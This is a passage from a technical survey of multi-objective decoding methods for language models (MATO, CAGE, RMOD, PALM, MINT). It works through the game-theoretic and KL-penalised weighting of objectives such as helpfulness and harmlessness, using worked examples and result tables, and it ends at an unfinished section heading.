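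Using Qwen3-0.6B on 100 prompts, Luo and colleagues compared the sum with the average score per token and with a moving average. The moving average multiplies the old value by 0.95 and adds 0.05 times the newest token's score, so a token's contribution halves about every 14 tokens. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on four preferences. The mean of the lowest ratings was 1.87 with the sum, 1.83 with the per-token average and 1.90 with the moving average. The mean of all ratings was 2.76, 2.85 and 2.88, respectively. These differences are small for 100 prompts, but they give no reason to prefer the sum. Averages also change the weights much less than the sum does at the same τ. For example, a gap of 0.3 between two averages gives weights of only (0.43, 0.57) at τ = 1.

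### How MATO chooses the next token

MATO combines the prompted versions of the model with the adjusted weights:

π_mix(s) is proportional to π_ref(s | C) · Π_k π_ref(s | c_k)^(w_k).

The product over k is the MOD rule. The extra factor uses a single prompt, C, which lists all the preferences and the initial weights. Luo and colleagues include this factor to keep the text coherent, and it also lets the weights the user stated keep some influence. Because the exponents add up to 2, the combination is more concentrated than its parts. If every prompt gave three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the combination would give them 78%, 20% and 2%.

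The method then updates this distribution 80 times per token, each time moving it further from the unprompted model while charging for distance from π_mix. The procedure sounds complicated, but every update only adds multiples of the same two sets of log-probabilities. With the paper's settings, the 80 updates together have the same effect as one formula:

log π(s) = log π_ref(s) + 1.93 · ( log π_mix(s) − log π_ref(s) ) + constant.

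They therefore nearly double the change that the prompts make to each token's log-probability.

### Results for the lowest-scored preference

The main test used 945 queries, each with four equally weighted preferences covering style, the reader's background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4o again gave ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows the lowest of each query's four ratings, averaged over all queries. OPAD is an earlier method that puts all the preferences in one prompt and strengthens that prompt's effect.

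| Model | One prompt | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.64 | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.23 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.92 | 4.02 | 4.12 |

MATO had the highest score on every model, but its lead over OPAD ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the responses of the four smaller models, the lead was 0.04 to 0.07 on each. The paper gives no error bars. A larger model with a simple prompt did far better than a smaller model with MATO.

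Luo and colleagues also tested Qwen3-0.6B with parts of the method removed, to see how much each part contributes to the lowest rating. In this table, "amplification" means the 80 updates.

| Weights | Without amplification | With amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at their initial values | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| Adjusted during generation | 1.83 | 1.87 |

Adjusting the weights adds 0.21 without amplification but only 0.07 with it. Fixed weights with stronger steering therefore achieve most of the gain, at least on this small model.

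The adjustment can help only if the sums correctly identify the neglected objective. Luo and colleagues compared the sums with ratings from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sums identified the highest- and lowest-rated objectives with 76% to 83% accuracy. The researchers have not compared the sums with human ratings.

MATO's advantage over OPAD seems to grow with the number of preferences. Its average rating was at most 0.02 higher with two to four preferences, but with six it was 3.88 compared with OPAD's 3.65. Each objective adds another pass through the model, so the time per token rose from 0.16 seconds with two objectives to 0.56 with ten. Running the passes in parallel reduced this to between 0.12 and 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.06 for a single prompt.

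In a separate test with helpfulness and humour, the user's weights still had a clear effect. As they changed, MATO produced a more even front and higher rewards than the other prompt-based methods. The combined prompt may explain some of this, since it includes the initial weights throughout the response.

### Weights as limits in a game

CAGE, by Chen and colleagues, keeps the user's weights fixed but treats them as upper limits on each objective's influence. It is based on the common-agency game from economics, in which several parties offer payments to one agent to influence its actions. Here the agent is the frozen language model, and the parties are the objectives.

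At every step, CAGE takes the 50 most likely next tokens and computes a reward q_j(s) for each token s and objective j, using GenARM's token-level reward models. Player j then offers an incentive y_j(s) between 0 and w_j q_j(s). (These limits only make sense for non-negative rewards, although the log-ratios that CAGE uses as rewards can be negative.) If Y(s) is the total of all the incentives for a token, the model chooses it with probability

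π(s) proportional to π_ref(s) · exp( Y(s)/β ).

Each player's payoff is the average of w_j q_j(s) − y_j(s) under π. A larger offer makes a valued token more likely but subtracts more from the player's payoff. A solver finds the best offer for each player given the others' offers, and repeats this until the offers stop changing. The result is an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its own offer.

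Theorem 3 of Chen and colleagues describes the equilibrium for J objectives as the policy that maximises

average of Σ_j w_j q_j(s) − Jβ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − Jβ · max_s log( π_ref(s)/π(s) ).

The first two terms are the objective for a fixed weighted sum, except that the KL penalty is J times as strong. The last term adds a penalty that depends on the token whose probability has fallen most relative to the reference model. According to the theorem, the game therefore gives the same result as fixed weights with stronger penalties for departing from the reference model.

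That description is approximate because the proof treats one term as constant although it changes with the policy. Solving the game directly can give a different answer. Suppose the reference model gives "Sure", "Before" and "Sorry" equal probabilities and β = 1. The rewards in the table already include the weights.

| | Sure | Before | Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted helpfulness reward | 4 | 3 | 0 |
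| Weighted harmlessness reward | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Fixed weighted sum | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| Fixed weighted sum, KL penalty doubled | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Theorem 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Equilibrium of the game | 39% | 22% | 39% |

The game makes the compromise, "Before", the least likely choice. Setting the derivative of a player's payoff to zero shows that each player reduces its offer for every token by the same amount, about 2.6 in this example, and offers nothing for tokens worth less than that to it. Both players reduce their offers for "Before", so its total incentive falls from 6 to 0.9. Only one player offers anything for "Sure", so its total falls from 4 to 1.4. The effect is weaker when the rewards are large compared with β. At β = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues use, "Before" would have a probability of 88%, compared with almost 100% under the fixed weighted sum.

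In experiments, CAGE did much better than its competitors on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows the results for Alpaca-7B on 1,000 test prompts.

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114.1 | 0.513 | – |
| GenARM | 110.7 | 0.506 | 22.3 |
| PARM | 102.6 | 0.502 | 14.3 |
| CAGE | 261.3 | 0.795 | 67.0 |

Chen and colleagues describe the improvements as more than 200% in hypervolume and more than 150% in average weighted reward, but their figures show increases of 129% and 55% over MOD, the strongest competitor. When the same scorers steered Alpaca-65B, CAGE's hypervolume was 36% higher than GenARM's.

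The gains were much smaller with three objectives. On helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, hypervolume rose from 7.17 with GenARM to 7.26, and average weighted reward rose from 0.684 to 0.723. GenARM did better when the weight on helpfulness was zero.

These comparisons don't show whether the game itself is responsible for the difference. The version of GenARM tested here multiplied the reward models' log-probabilities by the preference weights alone, then added them. CAGE also divides its incentives by β = 0.1, so it can steer up to ten times as strongly. Comparing CAGE with a fixed weighted sum of the same rewards at the same β would separate the effect of the game from that of stronger steering, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. The weighted sum would also be faster, because it needs no solver.

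## Computing worst-case weights during generation

Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), which Son and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, is a game between the language model and an imaginary opponent, whereas CAGE is a game between the objectives. In RMOD, the model maximises the weighted value of the text, while the opponent chooses the preference weights that minimise it. The user doesn't supply any weights, and the software solves the game again for every block of text.

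### The game and its payoff

Let z be a possible next block and V_i(z) its value for objective i, as in controlled decoding. A policy π that picks blocks at random has the expected value V_i(π) = Σ_z π(z) V_i(z). RMOD looks for the policy that solves

max over π, min over w, of λ Σ_i w_i V_i(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL penalty doesn't depend on the weights, so the opponent can only change the sum. A weighted average is never lower than the smallest of the numbers in it. Once the policy is fixed, the opponent therefore can't do better than put all the weight on the objective with the lowest expected value. The policy's task is the same as maximising

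λ · min_i V_i(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This version has no weights, but it is hard to solve directly because the policy has a separate probability for every possible block. Reintroducing the weights allows a search over a few numbers instead.

A value is the predicted reward of the finished response, so it reflects the text written so far. If the earlier blocks make a harmless response almost certain, every candidate has a high harmlessness value, and the weight moves to another objective. In one response that Son and colleagues analyse, conciseness had most of the weight for most of the text, but helpfulness had some at the beginning and the end. The weight on helpfulness kept the response from becoming too short to answer the request.

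### Why the order of max and min can be swapped

In the game above, the policy moves first and the opponent then chooses the weights. The game is easier to solve if the weights are fixed first, but changing the order of moves can change the result. Suppose there are only two candidate blocks.

| Block | Value for objective 1 | Value for objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

This example leaves out the KL penalty and requires the policy to choose a single block. If the policy chooses first, its payoff is zero, because the opponent puts all the weight on objective 2 if it picks A and on objective 1 if it picks B. If the opponent chooses first, its best choice is weights of 1/3 and 2/3, which make both blocks worth 2/3, so the policy gains 2/3 by moving second.

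Choosing at random removes this advantage. A policy that picks A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3 has an expected value of 2/3 for both objectives, so its weighted value is 2/3 for any weights, even weights chosen after the policy is fixed.

The minimax theorem extends this to games with a KL penalty. Son and colleagues cite two versions, by John von Neumann (1928) and Maurice Sion (1958). Here, the theorem requires that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, and likewise for weights. The payoff must also be concave in the policy and convex in the weights. It is linear, and therefore convex, in the weights. It is concave in the policy because V_i(π) is linear in π and the convex KL divergence is subtracted. RMOD also meets the condition on mixtures of policies, since in theory it sets the probability of each block directly. A neural network with a fixed number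 of parameters might not, because it may be unable to produce some mixtures of its possible output distributions.

### Reducing the game to one convex problem

With the order swapped, the policy faces fixed weights, and its best reply is the formula from single-objective alignment:

π_w(z) = π_ref(z) · exp( λ Σ_i w_i V_i(z) ) / Z(w).

Z(w) is the average of the exponential factor under the reference model. As in the proof of that formula, the payoff can be rewritten as

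λ Σ_i w_i V_i(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log Z(w) − KL(π ‖ π_w).

The best reply makes the last term zero, which leaves log Z(w). The opponent then has to minimise this amount, so the worst-case weights are the solution to

minimise log E_ref[ exp( λ Σ_i w_i V_i(z) ) ] over all allowed weights w,

where E_ref is the average over blocks from the reference model. The policy no longer appears in the problem. With two objectives, only one number remains to be found, because the weights add up to one.

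The problem is convex. For any fixed policy, the payoff is a straight line in the weights, or a plane if there are more than two objectives. At each w, log Z(w) is the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of straight lines can only bend upwards. Any local minimum is therefore global, so gradual improvement can't get stuck at a worse solution. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a similar convexity result for policies that take many actions in sequence and receive a bonus for entropy, or randomness. An entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, apart from a constant.

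The KL penalty also ensures that any given weights have exactly one best policy. Without it, A and B are equally good under weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and so is every mixture of them, even though always picking A leaves objective 2 with a value of 0. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* has an example of the same problem, in which solving for the weights leads to a nearly optimal max-min policy only with the entropy bonus.

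### Equal expected values at the solution

The derivative of log Z(w) with respect to one weight is

E_ref[ λ V_i(z) · exp( λ Σ_j w_j V_j(z) ) ] / Z(w) = λ V_i(π_w).

Moving a small amount of weight ε from objective i to objective j therefore changes log Z by about ελ( V_j(π_w) − V_i(π_w) ). At the minimum, no such move can lower log Z. If both objectives have positive weight, weight can move in either direction, so their expected values must be equal. If only objective i has positive weight, weight can only move from i to j, so j's expected value must be at least as high as i's.

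All objectives with positive weight therefore share the lowest expected value, and objectives with zero weight lie at or above it. Son and colleagues derive these conditions with Lagrange multipliers. They state that a zero-weight objective has a strictly higher value, but its value can also equal the lowest. The conditions also show that the weights and the policy form an equilibrium. All the weight is on objectives tied for the lowest value, so the opponent can't gain by moving it.

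MATO needs the user's initial weights as an anchor to keep all the weight from going to one objective. RMOD can spread the weight without an anchor because it accounts for how the policy changes in response to the weights. As an objective gains weight, the policy favours it more, and its value rises until another objective's value is equally low.

### The example in full

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and λ = 1. The weighted values are 2w_1 for A and w_2 = 1 − w_1 for B. The odds of A against B under the best reply are

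exp( 2w_1 − (1 − w_1) ) = exp( 3w_1 − 1 ).

If p is the probability of A, the expected values are 2p and 1 − p. They are equal when p = 1/3, so the odds of A are 1/2. Setting exp(3w_1 − 1) to 1/2 gives w_1 = (1 − log 2)/3 ≈ 0.10, so the worst-case weights are about 0.10 and 0.90. The table compares them with other weights.

| Weights | Probability of A | Expected value, objective 1 | Expected value, objective 2 | log Z |
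|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.620 |
| 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.610 |
| 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.781 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.12 | 1.434 |

Equal weights favour A because its two values have the larger sum. They leave objective 2 at 0.38, less than the 0.50 it would have without steering. The worst-case weights raise objective 2 to 0.67 but lower objective 1 from 1.24 to 0.67.

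The lowest expected value at the solution is 0.667, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.057. Their difference, 0.610, is also the minimum of log Z. The payoff is therefore the same whichever player commits first, consistent with the minimax theorem.

The example also contradicts an appendix to *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), which describes the same game for complete responses. The appendix states that a single reward always takes all the weight at the solution, so one only has to compute log Z for each reward alone and pick the lowest. But log Z is convex in the weights, and the minimum of a convex function often lies between the extremes, as it does here. The shortcut would pick objective 2, with a log Z of 0.620 against 1.434 for objective 1, while the mixed weights reach 0.610. Training for objective 2 alone would also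 leave objective 1 at 0.54.

A third objective whose value is 1 for both blocks is above 0.67, so it gets zero weight and nothing else changes. If its value is instead 0.4 for both blocks, it gets all the weight. Every block then has the same exponential factor, so the policy is the same as the reference model, under which the three expected values are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.40. Objective 2 stays at 0.50, although steering towards B would raise it. An objective that no candidate can improve can therefore prevent steering towards any of the others.

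### What λ does to the weights

For other values of λ, the same calculation gives

w_1 = max( 0, 1/3 − log 2/(3λ) ).

The table applies this formula to the five values of λ that Son and colleagues tested.

| λ | Worst-case weights | Probability of A | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 / 1 | 0.48 | 0.95 and 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 / 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 and 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
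| 5 | 0.29 / 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 |

When λ is small, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. Objective 2 then has the lower expected value even with all the weight on it, so the opponent keeps all the weight there. At λ = log 2 ≈ 0.69, the two expected values become equal while the weight on objective 1 is still zero. Above that point, putting all the weight on objective 2 would push the policy so far towards B that objective 1 would have the lower expected value.

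The policy stops changing at λ ≈ 0.69 because the lower objective has reached 0.67, its highest possible value with only these two blocks. Increasing λ further changes only the weights. A larger λ makes each difference in weighted value affect the odds more strongly, so less lopsided weights are enough to keep the odds at 1 to 2. As λ grows, the weights approach 1/3 and 2/3, the solution without a penalty.

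Son and colleagues expect the opposite pattern, with a larger λ concentrating the weights on fewer objectives and a smaller λ making them more equal, and they report that their experiments confirm this. In the exact solution, the weights can be concentrated at large λ if one objective stays lowest even when the policy does all it can to raise it. But a very small λ doesn't lead to equal weights. For small λ, log Z(w) is close to λ Σ_i w_i V_i(π_ref), and putting all the weight on the objective with the lowest value under the reference model minimises this sum. Only objectives that are nearly tied under the reference model could share the weight. The reported pattern may come from the approximate calculation of the weights.

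### The practical algorithm

The exact calculation requires the value of every possible block. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^72 possible blocks of 16 tokens, so RMOD uses a sample. Like block-wise controlled decoding, it draws K candidate blocks from the frozen model and keeps one, but it computes new weights before choosing. It starts with initial weights and updates them a fixed number of times, shifting weight towards the objectives with the lowest expected values. It then keeps the block with the highest weighted value under the final weights.

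The weight updates need little computation because they all reuse the same values. With 16 candidates and two objectives, there are 32 values, and neither the language model nor the value function has to run again. Luo and colleagues decided against solving a max-min problem at every token because it typically takes repeated updates and would need too much computation. RMOD solves one such problem per block, which means 16 for a 256-token response split into 16-token blocks.

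Before RMOD, the same group tested the idea on complete responses. Their 2024 workshop paper, *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, also aims to maximise the worst reward, using best-of-K sampling. It presents the method as a demonstration and suggests looking for more practical algorithms.

### Updating the weights

A standard way to update the weights is the multiplicative-weights rule,

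w_i ← w_i · exp( −ηλ V_i(π_w) ) / N,

where η sets the step size and N makes the new weights add up to one. An objective with a high expected value loses weight relative to the others. The rule stops changing the positive weights when their objectives have equal expected values, as the solution requires. The sampled blocks z_1 to z_K provide an estimate of each expected value:

V_i(π_w) ≈ Σ_k s_k V_i(z_k) / Σ_k s_k, with s_k = exp( λ Σ_j w_j V_j(z_k) ).

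In the example with λ = 1 and η = 1, this rule moves equal weights to (0.30, 0.70) after one update, (0.22, 0.78) after two and (0.11, 0.89) after ten. By then the expected values are 0.68 and 0.66, close to the exact solution. With λ = 0.1, each update is much smaller. Ten updates reach only (0.37, 0.63), although the exact weights are (0, 1). Stopping after a fixed number of updates therefore makes the weights look more equal when λ is small, which is the pattern Son and colleagues report.

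Their own rule minimises Z instead of log Z. This has the same solution, but the size of the updates depends heavily on λ because the derivative of Z is Z times that of log Z. At equal weights in the example, Z is 2.2 for λ = 1 but about 11,000 for λ = 10. A step size that works well for λ = 1 would overshoot badly for λ = 10 and could push nearly all the weight onto one objective.

The appendix of Son and colleagues gives the update as

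w_i ← w_i · exp( −η Σ_z π_ref(z) · exp( λ Σ_j w_j V_j(z) ) · λ w_i V_i(z) ).

The sum runs over all possible blocks, so each one needs the factor π_ref(z). The practical version in equation (9) of the paper sums over only the K sampled blocks but, as printed, keeps this factor. That counts the reference probability twice, because the frozen model already produces likely blocks more often. The correct factor for a sampled block is 1/K.

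The extra factor matters for long blocks. A 16-token block has a probability of about 0.000015 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and about 0.00028 if every token has a probability of 0.6. The second block would count about 18 times as much as the first in the update, even if both appeared once in the sample. The updates would also be so small that the weights would hardly move unless η were extremely large.

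The printed rule also doesn't rescale the weights to add up to one. When the values are positive, every update makes all the weights smaller. In the example with λ = 1 and η = 1, using exact averages instead of samples, two updates take the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.11 and 0.26. Scaling both weights by the same factor wouldn't change which block has the highest weighted value, but their proportions are wrong too. With more updates, their ratio approaches 1 to 2, which gives blocks A and B the same weighted value.

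Rescaling alone after each update would not correct this. The printed exponent contains an extra w_i, so the rescaled rule settles where the products w_i V_i(π_w) are equal, not where the expected values are equal. In the example, that again gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3 instead of 0.10 and 0.90. The extra w_i comes from treating the weights as separate exponentials when taking the derivative, without requiring them to add up to one. Removing it and rescaling gives the multiplicative-weights rule. Code that computes the derivative automatically through a softmax would also have the right solution, so these errors affect the method's results only if the software uses the printed formulas.

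### What the sample and the final choice leave out

Even with a correct update, 16 candidates give only a rough estimate of the weights. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, a sample of 16 contains eight of each on average, but a six-to-ten split is common. At λ = 1, the exact worst-case weight on objective 1 is 0.10, but the estimate is 0.27 with six As and ten Bs, and 0 with ten As and six Bs.

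A small sample can also miss rare blocks with very high values. A block with a probability of 1% is absent from 85% of samples of 16. At a large λ, such a block may account for most of Z, because Z depends exponentially on its value. If the sample misses it, the software finds the worst-case weights for only the sampled candidates, and these weights may differ a lot from those for everything the model could write.

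The values are also approximate, and they don't include the effect of steering later blocks. An objective that is behind now may be easy to improve later, but the game for the current block doesn't reflect this.

The final choice of a block also departs from the theory. The equilibrium policy chooses at random, picking A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3 in the example. Sampling from the K candidates in proportion to s_k would approximate this without running either network again, but Son and colleagues keep the block with the highest weighted value. At weights of 0.10 and 0.90, the weighted value is 0.20 for A and 0.90 for B, so the algorithm picks B whenever the sample contains it. Objective 1 then has a value of 0 instead of the 0.67 expected under the equilibrium policy.

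## What worst-case weights guarantee and what fixed weights give

Fixed weights and worst-case weights both lead to a policy of the form π_w. Fixed weights make one chosen weighted sum as high as the KL penalty allows, but any single objective may still do badly. Worst-case weights make the lowest expected value among the objectives as high as possible, though this often lowers the average.

### What fixed weights guarantee

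Without a KL penalty, a policy that maximises a weighted sum with only positive weights is on the Pareto front, as explained earlier. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes on decisions under uncertainty, proves that even if some weights are zero, the policy is at least weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on every objective, though one may do better on some and equally well on the rest. Conversely, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights, as long as policies can choose at random between responses. Fixed weights can therefore achieve any Pareto-optimal trade-off between average rewards, but finding the right weights is difficult.

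With a KL penalty, any policy that does better than π_w on one objective and no worse on the rest must have a larger KL divergence from the reference model. The weighted sum under π_w is also at least as high as under the reference model, because π_w maximizes the weighted sum minus the penalty, and the reference model's penalty is zero.

None of this prevents an individual objective from getting worse. In the worked example with blocks A and B, whose values are (2, 0) and (0, 1), equal weights at λ = 1 raise the average of the two expected values from 0.75 to 0.81 but lower the expected value for objective 2 compared with no steering. If A were worth 20 for objective 1 instead of 2, the policy would pick B less than 0.01% of the time, and the expected value for objective 2 would fall almost to zero.

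### The loss from using the wrong weights

Let v be the weights that match what a user wants and w the weights that the developer actually uses. Write V_i(π) for the expected reward for objective i, and

J_w(π) = Σ_i w_i V_i(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The user's loss is J_v(π_v) − J_v(π_w). Since π_w maximises J_w, the difference J_w(π_w) − J_w(π_v) is never negative, so adding it to the loss gives an upper bound. The KL terms cancel, which leaves

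loss ≤ Σ_i (v_i − w_i) · ( V_i(π_v) − V_i(π_w) ).

The loss can therefore be large only if the weights are far apart and the two policies earn very different rewards. If no weight is off by more than δ, the loss is at most 2δR, where R is the largest total of absolute expected rewards that any policy reaches. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for the KL penalty and other bounded penalties.

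For the KL penalty, the proof of the best-policy formula also gives the loss exactly, as β · KL(π_w ‖ π_v). When the two sets of weights are close, this is approximately

Var( Σ_i (v_i − w_i) r_i ) / (2β),

where Var is the variance over responses from π_v. Doubling a small error in the weights therefore makes the loss about four times as large. The table shows the hunting example for a user who wants equal weights, when the developer puts too much weight on helpfulness.

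| Helpfulness weight used | Loss without a penalty | Loss at β = 2 | Bound 2δR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.19 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 8.4 |

Without a penalty, there is no loss until the weight passes 0.71, where the best response switches from the list with advice to the plain list. With the penalty, the loss starts immediately but grows smoothly. The bound is far above the actual loss in every row, but a developer can calculate it without knowing the responses.

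Equal steps in the weights don't produce equal steps in behaviour. Kim and colleagues used MOD to combine Alpaca-7B models and asked the combined model whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. With equal weights, the answer was almost the same as with all the weight on one objective, while weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 gave an answer unlike those at either extreme.

Their algorithm, PALM, uses such patterns to build a small set of policies so that, for any weights, at least one is close to optimal. The highest achievable value of J_w is convex in w, so at a point between two weight settings it can't exceed the corresponding weighted average of their values. PALM uses this limit to skip settings that an existing policy already covers. For helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it computed policies at 14 of 61 settings and kept six. A user can then compare six sets of answers instead of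 stating weights. The guarantee covers only the weighted sum, so a policy in the set may still do very badly on one objective.

### The highest possible floor

Maximin over all weights is the same as maximising the lowest expected value. Call it the floor, F(π) = min_i V_i(π). The robust policy π\* maximises F(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)/λ. For any other policy π, it follows that

F(π) − F(π\*) ≤ ( KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) ) / λ.

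A policy can have a higher floor only if it moves further from the reference model, by at least λ units of KL divergence for each extra unit of floor. Taking π to be the reference model shows that steering with worst-case weights never lowers the floor, whereas equal weights lowered it in the example with blocks A and B. The floor also applies to users whose weights are unknown, because a weighted average of the expected values can't be lower than the smallest of them.

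Without a KL penalty, the robust policy may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. In an example by Grand-Clément, policies can achieve various pairs of expected rewards, including (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0.5, 4), but none gets more than 1 for objective 1. The policies at (1, 1) and (1, 2) both have the highest possible minimum reward, so maximin may select (1, 1) even though (1, 2) is just as good for objective 1 and better for objective 2. Positive fixed weights would never select (1, 1). The worst-case weights here are 1 and 0, so maximin ignores differences in objective 2's reward as long as it is at least 1.

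Grand-Clément proves that at least one maximin solution is fully Pareto-optimal. One such solution is the one with the largest sum among those with the highest minimum, which here is (1, 2). Maximin can't select (0.5, 4), which is also on the Pareto front, but fixed weights select it whenever the weight on objective 1 is below 0.8.

A KL penalty breaks ties by choosing the policy closest to the reference model, even if another policy has a higher reward on one objective. Suppose the only possible responses have rewards of (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the reference model gives each half the time. The lower of the two expected rewards is 1 under every policy, so the robust policy stays at the reference model, with expected rewards of 1 and 1.5. Always giving the better response would raise the expected reward on objective 2 to 2 without lowering objective 1, but it would increase the KL divergence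 by 0.69 and leave the minimum at 1. At λ = 1, equal weights give the better response 62% of the time.

### The same policies with different weights

RMOD selects weights but does not add a new kind of policy. With the KL penalty, a developer who set the worst-case weights by hand would get the same policy as solving the game. The same is true of RMOD's practical algorithm, since it keeps the block with the highest weighted sum.

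If RMOD does better than fixed weights, it can only be because its weights are better on average or because they change between prompts and blocks. A comparison with equal weights doesn't distinguish between these explanations. For example, if harmlessness is nearly always the lowest-scoring objective, a fixed weight of 0.8 on harmlessness might achieve most of the gain without solving a game at every block.

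### Expected values and single responses

The floor applies to the average reward over the policy's possible responses, so a single response can fall far below it. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give three responses, with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The objectives are symmetric, so the worst-case weights are equal. At λ = 10, the robust policy gives these responses 42%, 42% and 16% of the time. The expected reward is 0.48 on each objective, but 84% of responses score zero on one of them.

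For example, three responses might have rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. With equal weights, their weighted sums are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so software that keeps the response with the highest sum returns one that gets zero on one objective. This happens with any weights that sum to 1, because one weight is always at least 0.5 and so (1, 0) or (0, 1) scores higher than (0.4, 0.4). Software that compares the responses by their lowest reward selects (0.4, 0.4) instead.

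In general,

average of min_i r_i(x,y) ≤ min_i ( average of r_i(x,y) ),

and the two sides are far apart when different responses fail on different objectives. A developer who cares about the left-hand side can treat the minimum as one ordinary reward. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( λ min_i r_i(x,y) ), with no weights and no game. In the example, it gives the third response 96% of the time, and both expected rewards fall from 0.48 to 0.40.

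For unfinished text, this would require a value function trained to predict the minimum reward. Taking the minimum of the separate value functions isn't enough. If a block leads equally often to responses with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), both of its values are 0.5, so their minimum is 0.5, but the minimum reward of every finished response is 0.

In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use each reply's lowest reward to build DPO training pairs. They sample eight replies at each turn of a conversation, then label the reply with the highest minimum reward as preferred and the reply with the lowest minimum as rejected. They break ties by the sum of the rewards. They tested this on emotional-support conversations, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring each reply from 0 to 1 for practical progress and for emotional quality. The table shows averages over 406 replies.

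| Model | Progress | Emotional quality | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate examples | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| MINT | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

For the first model, the lower of the two average scores is 0.47, but the average of each reply's lower score is 0.37, so many replies score much better on one objective than on the other. The comparison with this model doesn't isolate the effect of using the minimum, because the model had no preference training. The same judge also chose the training pairs and scored the results.

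The minimum and the average are two ends of a range. Tu and colleagues describe it with the power mean of two scores,

M_p(a, b) = ( (a^p + b^p)/2 )^(1/p),

which is the average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean √(ab) as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p falls without limit. Compare scores of (0.9, 0.3) with (0.5, 0.5). The average prefers the lopsided pair by 0.60 to 0.50, and so does the geometric mean, by 0.52 to 0.50. At p = −1, the harmonic mean, the balanced pair wins by 0.50 to 0.45.

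Selecting the response with the highest minimum reward protects against a poor result on any one objective only as far as the reward models are accurate. Son and colleagues generated 16 complete responses per prompt and selected one this way. GPT-4o then rated responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the selected response's lower rating beat the reference model's lower rating on 52.6% of prompts. Selecting by the equally weighted sum of rewards achieved 57%. They attribute the weaker result to over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward model, since selecting by that reward alone did even worse, at 51.1%.

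### Blocks, prompts and averages

RMOD solves a separate game for each block and assumes that the reference model will write the rest, so its guarantee covers only the next block, not the finished response. Suppose one candidate block has values of 8 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and another has 5 for both. Maximin favours the second block. But suppose later steering could add safety advice that raises the first to 8 and 7, and could raise the second only to 6 and 6. The first block would then have led to a higher minimum value.

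With exact values and fixed weights, each block's expected weighted value is at least what the reference model would have given. These improvements add up across blocks, so the finished response's expected weighted reward is no lower than the reference model's. The floor has no such guarantee, because the worst-case weights can change after every block.

The same problem arises between prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common. The reference model's expected rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness are 10 and 3 on the first prompt, and 3 and 10 on the second. On either prompt, steering could make both rewards 4. With a weak KL penalty, maximin steers on both prompts. This raises the lower reward on each prompt from 3 to 4, but reduces each objective's average over the two prompts from 6.5 to 4.

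Protecting the average over prompts calls for a different game, in which the opponent chooses one set of weights for all prompts. The worst-case weights then minimise

average over prompts x of log Z(x, w),

where Z(x, w) is the normalising constant for prompt x. A developer can solve this once, in advance, on a sample of prompts. The best floor for average rewards therefore comes from fixed weights, though not usually from equal ones. Weights that change with the prompt are useful only if each prompt needs its own floor. Son and colleagues aim for that. Even their fine-tuned robust baseline takes the lowest expected reward on each prompt before averaging over prompts.

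Guaranteeing a minimum reward on each prompt makes sense when one failure does serious harm, since a good answer to one person doesn't make up for dangerous advice to another. If the rewards measure style or length, the average over prompts may matter more.

### The price of a higher floor

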